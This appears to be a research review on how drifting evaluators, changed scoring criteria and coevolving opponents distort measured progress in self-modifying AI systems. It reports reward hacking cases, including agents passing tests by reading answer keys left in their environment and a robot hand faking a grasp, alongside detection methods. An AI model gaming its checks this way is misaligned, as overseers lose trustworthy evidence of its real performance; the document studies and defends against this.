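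σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are best. More data helps slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40%.

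Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly with √log M, as the theory predicts, although plain log M fitted almost as well. If the relationship also holds for self-modifying systems, a search guided by a judge trained on a fixed set of human verdicts can raise the true reward only to a limit, however long the search runs.

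Selection can have this effect even if no model is trained. Zhou had a small language model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose among them. With one program per problem, the share of programs the model approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

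A judge's accuracy before the search may not predict how accurate it remains during the search. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation error are equally robust. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before they score beat simpler ones in validation but often lose this advantage, or do worse, once another model trains against them.

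### Good rankings and bad updates

A search can also go wrong when its evaluator is accurate overall and nobody exploits it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Better Gets Worse* that an evaluator used for self-improvement should be judged on whether it can tell if a proposed replacement would be better than the current agent, rather than on the usual question of how well it ranks agents in general.

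Suppose a is the current agent and b is a proposed replacement. Wang, Yuan and colleagues compare two differences:

Δ_V = V(b) − V(a)

Δ_* = J(b; M[b]) − J(a; M[a])

V is the evaluator's score, and J is the agent's real value in deployment. M[b] is the world once agent b is in use, which may differ from M[a] because other drivers, players or users respond to the new agent. *Improvement fidelity* is how well Δ_V preserves the sign and order of Δ_* across the updates the improvement process proposes. One measure of it is the reversal rate, the share of updates with a positive Δ_V that have a negative Δ_*.

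Their proof that good overall rankings are not enough uses 100 agents whose real values run in equal steps from 0 to 1. An evaluator scores all of them correctly, except that it swaps the values of two neighbours. Its average error is about 0.0002, and its ranking is almost perfect. But if the improvement process always proposes replacing the better of these two neighbours with the worse one, the evaluator approves every proposal even though all of them are harmful.

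This is an extreme case, but self-modifying systems resemble it because they usually compare a version with a slightly edited copy of itself. The real differences are then small, so small errors can decide the outcome. Validation on a wide range of agents mostly tests easier comparisons. If an evaluator's error never exceeds ε for any agent, Δ_V has the correct sign whenever the real change is greater than 2ε. A bound on the average error doesn't guarantee this.

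Wang, Yuan and colleagues then looked for the problem in two simplified poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and in Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations. They examined 30 cases in each. Each case had a current agent, a fixed set of candidate updates, and the option of making no change. They compared the options that the proxy rated best with those that were best in deployment, after the other agents had adapted.

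In 51 of the 90 cases, the two sets of best options had nothing in common, so anyone who followed the proxy was certain to miss the best choice. Their choice wasn't necessarily worse than the current agent, and some of the losses may have been small. The comparison uses sets because 28 of the cases had ties for the best option.

In a separate experiment with Leduc poker, the proxy's reliability depended on how long the opponents had to adapt. Of the updates that the proxy rated as improvements, 2.5% turned out to be harmful when the opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% when they had eight. An evaluation that ends before the opponents have adapted would miss most of these reversals.

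All of this took place in simulations, and none of the agents was a language model rewriting its own code, so the 51 cases don't show how often real self-modifying systems choose badly. The mechanism seems most likely to matter where other people or programs respond to the system, as in negotiation or security, and less likely to matter where the system solves fixed programming problems.

### A judge that changes under the same name

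An evaluator can appear unchanged when the supplier of a commercial judge has updated the model but kept its name. This is criterion drift, but the search's own code and settings will not show it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that such updates, and the retirement of older models, can make it impossible to repeat an earlier evaluation with the same judge.

Known updates illustrate the possible effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, one update of Claude Sonnet moved the judge's severity by 45 points, and the next moved it nearly three times as far in the opposite direction. A correction based on the first update would have made the second shift worse. The researchers also sent the judges fixed test prompts with random variation switched off. When the provider restricted access to one of the models during the study, the researchers used these prompts to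 detect the change within hours.

The average score can hide more serious damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three openly available models grade the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small was more lenient on average, but the larger problem was that it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a search kept the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have replaced 59% of its selection. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. These updates were public, so the study shows what an update can do but not how often providers make silent ones.

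*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the regrading of old outputs into continuous monitoring. People first label a fixed set of outputs, and the current judge regrades items from that set at regular intervals. Because the items and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another to imitate a silent update, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 runs.

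The same property limits what the method can detect. Because the fixed set contains no outputs from recent versions, a judge can keep scoring it exactly as before while accepting more and more bad outputs of a new kind.

### Tasks that the system has come to know

A test also becomes less informative as a system learns the specific tasks in it. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the target includes performance on other examples. A self-modifying agent can overfit by reading the logs of its own attempts and writing advice into its prompts that helps only with those tasks, or by switching to a newer language model whose training data included the published answers.

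In the most direct case, the agent finds the answers during the test. Wahi reports that agents passed every case by reading answer keys left in their working environment, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi now plants test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Ordinary overfitting needs a different check. Wahi's system gives a warning when the pass rate on the tasks used for improvement rises while the pass rate on held-out tasks stays level or falls. With test sets of 9 to 100 cases, a single warning could easily be due to chance. Repeated warnings would be stronger evidence of overfitting. Held-out tasks can also become familiar, especially once they are public. To reduce this risk, Zhou used the newest available problems in the coding experiment.

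### How fresh labels reveal the drift

Scores from a fixed evaluator remain comparable with each other, but a ten-point gain late in the search may be weaker evidence that T has improved than the same gain early on. The scores alone can't show this, because they look the same whether or not T has improved.

Checking whether the evaluator still measures the same thing requires measuring the target directly on recent versions. Researchers can randomly sample outputs from an early version and a recent one, then have people or a more reliable test label them without using the evaluator's scores. If the evaluator accepts a larger share of the bad outputs from the recent version, or rejects a larger share of the good ones, its relation to the target has changed. The search must not have access to these labels, or it may start to optimise for them too.

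A small sample is enough to detect a large drift. Zhou found that false acceptance rose from 65% to 89%, a difference of about three standard errors if each stage had supplied only 50 wrong answers. A rise from 65% to 70% would need about 700 wrong answers from each stage to reach two standard errors, so a small check that finds no drift rules out only large changes.

Labels on a random sample show whether the evaluator is still reliable in general, but the search also requires evidence about the updates it is about to accept. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, describes a sufficient way to establish that a successor is better in deployment, which combines fresh paired evaluations of the old and new versions with an independently justified allowance for the difference between test and deployment.

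Such evaluations take a lot of resources, so Wang, Yuan and colleagues developed a method that picks the candidates for which a careful evaluation is most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four careful evaluations, the average loss from choosing the wrong update was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the evaluations were spread evenly. The method also helped in Leduc poker but made almost no difference in Kuhn poker, and the main result for Melting Pot was inconclusive.

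Fresh labels are only as reliable as the people or tests that supply them. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If recent versions have become better at producing work that merely looks right, human labellers may accept it for the same reasons as the evaluator, and their labels will match its judgments even though the system is no closer to the target. Running the program, checking the proof or waiting for the real outcome gives better protection where possible.

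## Why do comparisons across changed criteria fail?

When new labels show that an evaluator no longer tracks the target, the people running a search have good reason to replace the evaluator. After that, the first and newest versions' scores come from different criteria. The newest version can therefore have the higher score even if it would score below the first on every criterion the search has used.

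### Approved steps can lead downhill

Suppose a search produces four versions, a0 to a3, and changes its criterion after each of the first two steps. The table shows each version's score under each criterion, although a real search would compute only some of these scores.

| Version | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

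The search accepts a1 under V1 because 0.5 beats 0.4, a2 under V2 because 0.6 beats 0.5, and a3 under V3 because 0.7 beats 0.6. The reported scores rise steadily from 0.4 to 0.7, but a3 scores below a0 in all three columns.

Every approval was correct by the criterion in force, but the early steps lost more under other criteria than they gained under their own. Going from a0 to a1 gained 0.1 under V1 but lost 0.3 under V2 and 0.4 under V3. Going from a1 to a2 gained 0.1 under V2 but lost 0.3 under V1. The search scored each step only by the current criterion, so it did not record these losses.

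With one fixed criterion k, and leaving sampling noise aside, this cannot happen:

V_k(a3) − V_k(a0) = [V_k(a1) − V_k(a0)] + [V_k(a2) − V_k(a1)] + [V_k(a3) − V_k(a2)]

Suppose a system modifies itself three times, going from version a0 to a3, and criterion k scores each version. If k stays fixed, adding the three changes in score cancels the intermediate scores and leaves k(a3) − k(a0), so three positive steps must give a positive total. If k changes from one step to the next, the sum is no longer the difference between a3 and a0 under any single criterion.

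A single change of criterion is enough to cause the problem. When the search accepts a2, it has only switched from V1 to V2, and a2 is already worse than a0 under both. The problem remains even if each criterion is more accurate than the last. If V3 is the most accurate of the three, the best available judgment is that the search has lost 0.2.

The switch in criteria may also go unnoticed. In this example, a1 scores 0.5 under both V1 and V2, and a2 scores 0.6 under both V2 and V3, so someone who re-scored only the current version at each change would see no jump. Re-scoring a0 under V2 would have exposed the problem immediately. A further modification that restored a0 would count as progress, because a0 scores higher than a3 under V3. The reported score would then have risen from 0.4 to 0.9 in four approved steps, even though the system had returned to a0. Opponents that adapt to each other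 can produce similar cycles.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, avoid this problem by measuring each update with a common reference evaluator J* in a common environment E*:

Δr = r(S_{t+1}; J*, E*) − r(S_t; J*, E*)

Here S_t is the system after t updates and r is a measured risk, such as the rate of harmful actions, so a positive difference means the risk has risen. The evaluator that selects updates can change as long as J* and E* stay fixed, and the differences add up along a lineage. Gong and colleagues caution that such a difference does not prove the update caused the change, and that a fixed reference may miss new kinds of failure.

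### How much of a gain comes from the new version?

Suppose a developer moves from version a to version b and from criterion V1 to criterion V2, and reports that the score rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The full set of scores is:

| Version | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The *version effect* is the change in score from replacing the version while the criterion stays the same. The *criterion effect* is the change from replacing the criterion while the version stays the same. Together they make up the reported gain, but their sizes depend on which replacement comes first:

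Criterion first: (0.75 − 0.60) + (0.70 − 0.75) = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10

Version first: (0.64 − 0.60) + (0.70 − 0.64) = 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10

In the first calculation, b is worse than a, and a more lenient criterion hides the decline. In the second, b is better than a and accounts for 40% of the gain. Both calculations are correct, because b scores higher than a under V1 and lower under V2. Averaging them gives a version effect of −0.005, but b does not score half a point below a under either criterion.

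Whether b is an improvement therefore depends on the criterion. A developer who adopted V2 to correct a fault in V1 has a reason to report the loss of 0.05. If V1 and V2 measure different things that people value, the developer has to report both results or decide how much each one matters.

Two criteria can rank the same systems differently even when the graders stay the same. Iacob and colleagues had a panel of three automatic graders score proofs from an evolved prover and a human-designed one. The evolved prover had the higher mean score, 4.33 out of 7 against 4.07, but fewer of its proofs got full marks, 48.3% against 55.0%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but if they are real, a search that switched from mean scores to full marks would select the human-designed prover instead of the evolved one.

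The order of replacement makes no difference if the new criterion moves both versions by the same amount. The *interaction* measures the departure from this:

[V2(b) − V2(a)] − [V1(b) − V1(a)] = −0.05 − 0.04 = −0.09

Public leaderboards show how large interactions can be. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In one HAL test, agents act as airline customer-service staff. HAL ran the same language models on this test with a general-purpose scaffold and with one written for the test. The grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways, so it graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general one's. HAL stored most of the ungraded conversations as failures.

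Liu graded the missing conversations from the saved records by the benchmark's own rule. On the tasks that involved the airline's database, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, while the specialised scaffold's barely changed, which closed the 13-point gap between them. A self-modifying agent scored by the original grader could have gained many points just by learning to end conversations in the expected way.

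A deliberate correction can also affect agents unevenly. A new release of τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, changed the grading criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 verdicts changed, some to pass and others to fail. The models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and two models swapped places. Because the agents were not run again, these changes were entirely a criterion effect.

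Re-grading can introduce errors of its own. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the re-grading program misread the type of four saved files and rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but raised no error and still reported scores. Someone looking for a criterion effect could easily have attributed the drop to a change in criterion.

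Running the agents again adds random variation. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents improve by learning from records of their own work, one unchanged version scored 20.0% in one round and 42.5% in the next. Two other searches never adopted a modification, yet their scores varied by 12.5 and 15.0 points over the run.

This noise affects a split more than a single score because the interaction combines four measurements. If each score in the example came from a separate set of 200 tasks, the −9-point interaction would have a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the apparent disagreement between V1 and V2 could easily be due to chance. Grading the same saved outputs under both criteria removes much of the noise.

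Gong and colleagues add test conditions, such as the environment, as a further source of change. If the version, the evaluator and the conditions all change at once, they can be replaced one at a time in six orders, and each order could divide the score change among them differently. Re-scoring saved versions isolates the evaluator's effect only if the conditions stay the same.

### Old records can mislead the search

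Comparing results across changed criteria can make people's reports confusing. It can also change what the search does next, because many searches choose parents from accumulated records of passes and failures.

Suppose a search replaces a lenient judge with a strict one and keeps all its records. Version X passed 18 of 20 trials under the lenient judge and 6 of 20 under the strict one. Version Y, created after the change, passed 9 of 20 under the strict judge.

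| Version | Lenient judge | Strict judge | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 of 20 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Y | no trials | 9 of 20 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Y does better under the only judge that has assessed both versions, but X has the higher overall rate only because of its trials under the lenient judge. This is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses in the combined data.

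Suppose the search picks parents by random draws, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, and starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. The simplest version of that rule would pick X about 86% of the time from the combined records, but Y about 83% of the time from the strict judge's records alone. X's 18 passes from the lenient judge would also raise the clade rating of every ancestor of X.

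New evidence corrects the mistake only slowly. If X keeps passing 30% of its trials under the strict judge, it needs more than 60 strict trials in total before its combined rate falls below 45%. Until then, the search will tend to modify the weaker version. A change to a stricter judge generally favours older versions and can stall the search, while a change to a more lenient one favours newer versions and can make a stalled search appear to progress.

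The difference between two real judges can be even larger. In one of their searches, Iacob and colleagues used a series of automatic reviewers to assess code changes, and they could also check each change with tests. On 337 changes that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the verdicts were:

| Reviewer | Accepted changes that passed the tests | Accepted changes that failed the tests |
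|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers | 89% | 85% |
| Final reviewer | 47% | 19% |

At these rates, a coding agent whose changes all failed the tests would have a better record with the earlier reviewers (85%) than an agent whose changes all passed would have with the final reviewer (47%).

The Red Queen Gödel Machine normally deletes records that depend on a retired evaluator. In a comparison run on paper writing, Iacob and colleagues kept these records. Outdated evidence built up, and the search stopped replacing its reviewers and kept returning to the same versions.

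### Scores have different zeros and units

Adding up the gains from each step to measure overall progress assumes that a gain of 0.1 under one criterion is worth the same as a gain of 0.1 under another, and we cannot establish this from the scores alone.

The standard theory of utility makes the difficulty precise. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions of consistency, a utility function U can represent them. The person then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. But the preferences don't determine a unique function. For any positive number α and any number β,

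U′ = αU + β

represents exactly the same preferences. The choice of β sets the zero point, and the choice of α sets the unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees.

This freedom is harmless under a single utility function. Subtracting one utility from another cancels β, and α multiplies every gain by the same positive number, so a gain never turns into a loss. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would accept the same rewrites if its designers multiplied its utility function by ten.

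Two utility functions can each have their own zero and unit. If V1 and V2 in the example with versions a and b are treated as utilities, moving from a to b gains 0.04 under V1 and loses 0.05 under V2, for a total of −0.01. Halving V1's unit doubles all its values, so the total becomes 0.08 − 0.05 = +0.03. This changes the sign of the total without changing the preferences.

The reported gain V2(b) − V1(a) also depends on the zero points. Adding 0.2 to every V2 score would raise the gain from 0.10 to 0.30 without changing any preference.

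Pass rates run from 0, when the system solves no tasks, to 1, when it solves them all, but this scale does not fix how much of the target each task represents. Ten points on a set of easy repairs may represent much less of the target than ten points on a set of hard ones. People can choose weights for V1 and V2 and use the weighted sum as a single new criterion. Comparisons under it are sound if every version has a score on both parts and the weights stay fixed.

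An ordinary average also sets how much a gain on one score offsets a loss on another, even if nobody chose that trade-off. Iacob and colleagues had four automatic reviewers assess 100 papers from each of three AI writers. One writer came from a search with a fixed evaluator. The other two came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, one from a search that cost about the same as the fixed-evaluator search and the other from a search that cost about five times as much.

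| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-evaluator search | Red Queen writer, similar cost | Red Queen writer, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana reviewer prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The average acceptance rate rises by 17 points from the first writer to the second. Nearly half of that rise comes from the Hyperagents reviewer and almost none from the Sakana prompt. Each reviewer's influence on the change in the average depends on how much its acceptance rate varies between writers, which may have little to do with how well it judges papers.

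Acceptance rates from separate searches are even harder to compare. In another experiment by Iacob and colleagues, one search kept the same reviewer throughout, and by the end that reviewer accepted all of its writer's papers. A second search replaced its reviewers and ended with an acceptance rate of 90.1%. On a fixed set of papers with known human decisions, the first search's reviewer matched those decisions 78.2% of the time and the second's 95.0%. The first search's perfect acceptance rate is therefore little evidence that it had the better writer.

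### When a comparison survives

Changing the criterion reverses no comparisons if the old and new criteria rank the versions in the same order. In the first example, V2 and V3 both rank a0 first, followed by a3, a2 and a1, so only the switch from V1 to V2 reverses comparisons. If every criterion in a search gave the same ranking, each approved step, and therefore the whole sequence, would be an improvement under all of them, though the size of the improvement would still depend on the criterion.

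Even when a revision looks harmless, people need to check whether the old and new criteria give the same ranking. Another τ²-bench release corrected the grading of its banking tasks. In the runs that Liu re-graded, no pass turned into a failure. But some submissions gained more than others, and 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions on the leaderboard changed order. One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

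Two versions can also be compared when the criteria disagree about the full ranking, provided one *dominates* the other, meaning it scores at least as high under every criterion and higher under at least one. In the table of paper writers, both Red Queen writers dominate the writer from the fixed-evaluator search, even though the four reviewers' acceptance rates for that writer run from 1% to 64%. With 100 papers per writer, the strictest reviewer's difference between 1% and 2% is well within the noise, so the evidence comes mainly from the other three reviewers. Under those three, acceptance rises by a factor of 1.3 to 3.6 at similar cost.

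Neither Red Queen writer dominates the other, because three reviewers accept more papers from the longer search and the Hyperagents reviewer accepts slightly more from the shorter one. Such mixed results become common as criteria are added. If the criteria were unrelated, one of two versions would dominate the other in a quarter of cases with three criteria and in about 0.2% of cases with ten.

Even clear dominance shows only that one version does better than another on the criteria in use. If all the judges share a weakness, as they did in Zhou's experiment, a version that exploits it can dominate a better one.

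Converting scores from one criterion to another is easy only when the change affected them all in the same way. An accounting error on the HAL leaderboard doubled the reported cost in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked but left 46 correct, so halving every cost would have introduced new errors.

In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that adding a new result to an old ranking after a benchmark is revised assumes that the revision affects all candidates similarly. They recommend testing this by scoring some of the same candidates before and after the revision. If the scores shift by about the same amount and the ranking holds, the benchmark's maintainers can present the results as a linked series. Otherwise, Zhu and colleagues advise keeping the two sets of results separate. The τ²-bench airline revision would be poorly suited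 to linking because its score shifts ranged from −7 to +2.5 points and included a ranking reversal.

A revised rubric may also change which outputs count as correct. Lu holds that a comparison then requires either a common definition of correctness or an explicit translation between the old and new definitions.

A conversion can fit the available versions perfectly and still fail on another. In the first example, a0, a2 and a3 each score exactly 0.4 higher under V2 than under V1, so adding 0.4 converts their V1 scores to V2 scores. For a1, the same rule predicts 0.9, which would be the highest V2 score of the four, but a1 actually scores 0.5, the lowest. The rule fit the other three only because they happened to respond to the change in the same way. A self-modifying search keeps producing versions that may respond differently, so its operators have to test the conversion again on new versions.

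## What did earlier work on coevolving opponents learn about measuring progress?

In the 1990s, researchers who evolved game players and simulated robots against one another changed the criterion on purpose. In *competitive coevolution*, a program evolves two populations, such as pursuers and evaders, and scores each individual by how well it does against members of the other population. The opponents are part of the evaluator, so every change in one population changes the criterion for the other.

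Researchers coevolve opponents in the hope that the tests will get harder as the players improve. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) recounts how Hillis tried to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Ordinary evolution produced poor networks. Hillis then evolved a population of test lists against the networks, and the best result needed only one more comparison than the best known network. Hillis could measure progress by counting comparisons, which didn't depend on the test lists, but many coevolutionary searches have no such independent measure.

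### Testing against ancestors

If pursuers and evaders improve at the same rate, the catch rate can stay at 50% for the whole run. It can also rise without the pursuers improving, if the evaders lose a skill. Researchers call this the *Red Queen effect*. The name goes back to the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that species must keep evolving just to keep up with other evolving species. He took it from the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place, and the name of the Red Queen Gödel Machine also alludes to it.

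Cliff and Miller studied simulated pursuit and evasion in 1995 and proposed testing *current individuals against ancestral opponents*, or CIAO. The best pursuer of each generation faces the best evaders of all earlier generations, and the best evader faces the earlier pursuers. With invented catch rates, the results for three generations might be:

| | Evader 1 | Evader 2 | Evader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
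| Pursuer 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pursuer 2 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Pursuer 3 | 90% | 70% | 50% |

During the run, the search measures only the diagonal, where the catch rate is always 50%. Down each column, later pursuers catch the same evader more often, and along each row, later evaders escape the same pursuer more often, so both populations have improved against the opponents in the table. Bader-Natal and Pollack's *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* gives the general rule that two entries are comparable only if one side is the same in both.

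If pursuer 3 had caught evader 1 only 60% of the time, the pursuers would have lost an ability that pursuer 2 had. Real grids contain many such reversals and can be hard to read. Cartlidge found that CIAO plots can be ambiguous and recommended using other visualisations alongside them.

The grids also leave out most of the population. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that the result can depend on how researchers define the "best" member of a generation, and that champions reveal little about the rest. A population could lose most of its variety while its champions still win.

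### Games with a known right answer

*Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) studies these failures by reducing each player to a number or a list of numbers. Higher numbers are better, so an observer can tell a player's true quality from its numbers, while the search uses only the results of contests between players.

In the simplest game described in Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II*, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. When each player in two populations of 25 faced 15 opponents, both populations climbed to the maximum.

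When each player faced only one opponent, the populations repeatedly *disengaged*. Suppose one population has numbers between 50 and 60 and the other between 30 and 40. Players in the first always beat players in the second, so the scores don't distinguish 60 from 50 or 40 from 30, and both populations drift. The stalled searches that Iacob and colleagues observed under a fixed evaluator had a similar problem.

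In a harder game, each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher value for the number on which the two differ most. A player with ten sixes (total 60) loses to a player with one 10 and nine fives (total 55), because the largest difference is between the 10 and a 6. Noble reports that the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and never produced a good all-round player.

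Watson and Pollack also reversed the rule, so that the number on which two players are closest decides the contest. This makes superiority *intransitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example with two numbers per player. If a search starts from (0, 0) and replaces a player whenever a new one beats it, it can go round in a circle:

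| New player | Player it beats | Deciding number | New player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0, 0) | second: 1 against 0 | 3 |
| (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | second: 2 against 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | first: 0 against −1 | 0 |

The circle resembles the earlier example in which approved steps made the result worse. Noble reports that competition could lower true quality in the ten-number version of this game, and that random drift did not cause the decline.

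Intransitivity doesn't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals analysed a search that makes small random changes to one player and keeps each change that beats the current player. In the two-number game, half of the accepted changes raise both numbers, and the rest raise one number but lower the other by more. The average accepted change still raises both, and Funes and Pujals prove that the search moves upwards at a steady average speed. The search wanders only in games where the accepted changes average exactly zero. In some other games the average change is in the wrong direction, and later players become almost certain to lose to early ones. The proof doesn't cover Noble's case, which involved two populations and ten numbers.

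These games are very simple, but they may be representative of other problems, because Bucci and Pollack show in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resembles them.

### Progress against which opponents?

A player that beats its current opponent has improved in some sense, and much of the early confusion came from leaving that sense unstated. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, and again in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), separates three kinds of progress. Write V_O(a) for player a's average result against a set of opponents O. A change from a to b is progress against O if

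V_O(b) > V_O(a)

O contains the current opponents for *local progress*, the previous opponents for *historical progress*, and all possible opponents for *global progress*. Each kind of progress compares a and b under a single criterion, but the criterion differs between kinds, so a player can make one kind of progress without the others.

The last step of the circle above is local progress, because (0, 0) beats the current player, (−1, 2). Against all three players in the history, (0, 0) has one win, one loss and a draw with itself. The player it replaced has the same record, so the step is not historical progress.

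Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, observed a more damaging case. They evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, which competed in pairs to be closer to a cube when time ran out. After 500 generations, they had the champions from about every tenth generation compete against one another. One early champion could beat every sampled champion from the opposing population. The search had still replaced it with a creature that did better against its opponent at the time. The opposing population then evolved a counter-strategy that beat the new champion but would have lost to the old one.

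Historical progress can also occur without much global progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano with predator and prey robots. One group faced only the latest opposing champion, while the other also faced earlier champions. The second group was better at beating its own ancestors' opponents. But when the two groups competed against each other, the robots that had trained only against the latest champion sometimes won.

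Miconi and Channon found something similar when they tested champions from two separate runs against each other. Several champions had perfect records within their own run, but some of these beat far more opponents from the other run than others did. One population with several perfect records within its own run did worse overall than a population with none. Two runs are enough to show that these records can be misleading, but too few to estimate how often they are.

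According to Simione and Nolfi (2019), earlier competitive experiments had shown no evidence of long-term global progress. The most common outcome was a cycle in which populations abandoned and rediscovered similar strategies.

Progress is hard to measure because nobody can test a robot against every possible opponent. Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, avoided this difficulty by using a problem small enough to test every solution on all possible cases. Even complete results may not give a natural ranking of individuals if, for example, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) therefore measures the performance of whole populations, which can improve by adding effective strategies even when no single strategy is best.

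### What the remedies cost

In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed a *hall of fame*, which stores past champions and uses them as opponents for new players. This makes a population less likely to lose the ability to beat an old strategy, but the number of contests grows with the archive. If a population has 100 members and runs for 100 generations, testing each member against only the latest opposing champion takes 10,000 contests. Testing each member against every opposing champion so far takes 505,000. Drawing a few past champions at random takes far fewer contests than using them all, but may miss the one that would expose a lost ability.

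A larger archive doesn't guarantee broad progress. Funes and Pujals analysed a search that accepts a new player only if it beats all of the last N players. In a perfectly balanced intransitive game, this search still wandered at random. In most other games, it progressed only in the direction that won most often and left other promising directions unexplored. This may be one reason a hall of fame can produce steadier but narrower progress, as it did for Nolfi and Floreano's robots.

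Stanley and Miikkulainen's *dominance tournament* needs less computation. The first champion is automatically dominant, and a later champion becomes dominant only if it defeats every dominant player before it. In rock-paper-scissors, if rock is the first champion, paper becomes dominant because it beats rock. Scissors does not, because it beats paper but loses to rock, so the method doesn't count the cycle as continuing progress. However, new champions aren't tested against earlier champions that never became dominant, and one of these may still beat the latest dominant player. Miconi and Channon also object that the tournament discards much of the information about how the run developed.

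Nolfi and Floreano's *master tournament* keeps that information by matching every champion of one population with every champion of the other. For 500 generations, this takes 250,000 contests. Miconi and Channon used only 50 champions from each population, which took 2,500 contests. They could no longer see short-lived changes but could still see long-term trends, and they found the smaller grids of results easier to read.

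By Bader-Natal and Pollack's formulas, a run with 25 members per population and 100 generations needs 15,000 evaluations if only champions enter the grid, and 6.25 million if every member of both populations does. Using only every tenth generation reduces the larger figure to 62,500. They also consider keeping only the most recent generations in memory. This saves computation too, but if the memory is short, part of a cycle can look like progress. In the circle of three players, comparing each player only with the previous one would show a win at every step.

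Disengagement needs a different remedy because the current tests are too hard or too easy. Cartlidge's method, *reduced virulence*, gives less reward to opponents that defeat everyone, so that some players can still win. It worked in simple games and on sorting networks. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon eliminated disengagement in tasks with continuous scores by deciding wins and losses between members of the same population. A search can then distinguish two pursuers that both catch every evader, for instance by how quickly they do it.

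### From opponents to judges

A learned judge resembles a coevolving opponent because changes to it alter what the agent's score means. If a writer's acceptance rate stays at 50% while its judge becomes stricter, the writer may have improved, as the pursuers did in the first table. Researchers can check this as in the grid, by using stored papers and judges to hold one side fixed.

An opponent is meant to win, while a judge is meant to track a target such as the quality of a paper. If a pursuer discovers an odd manoeuvre that catches evaders, it has still caught them. But a writer can discover an odd phrase that wins acceptance without making the paper better. A high score from a strong judge is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a win against a strong opponent.

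This difference limits the use of the remedies for disengagement. Noble describes rewarding tests for separating good players from bad ones as clearly as possible. That works for sorting networks, because a network that leaves a list out of order has really failed. But a judge could separate papers clearly by length alone, so it needs to be rewarded for ranking them correctly, which requires some independent knowledge of the correct ranking.

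Yo and de Jong's *objective fitness correlation* measures this. It is the correlation between the scores that a search uses and the scores from all possible tests. For a learned judge, a sample of outputs with reliable human labels could replace the complete set of tests. A high correlation would be encouraging but would not rule out bad updates, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues' example of 100 agents illustrates.

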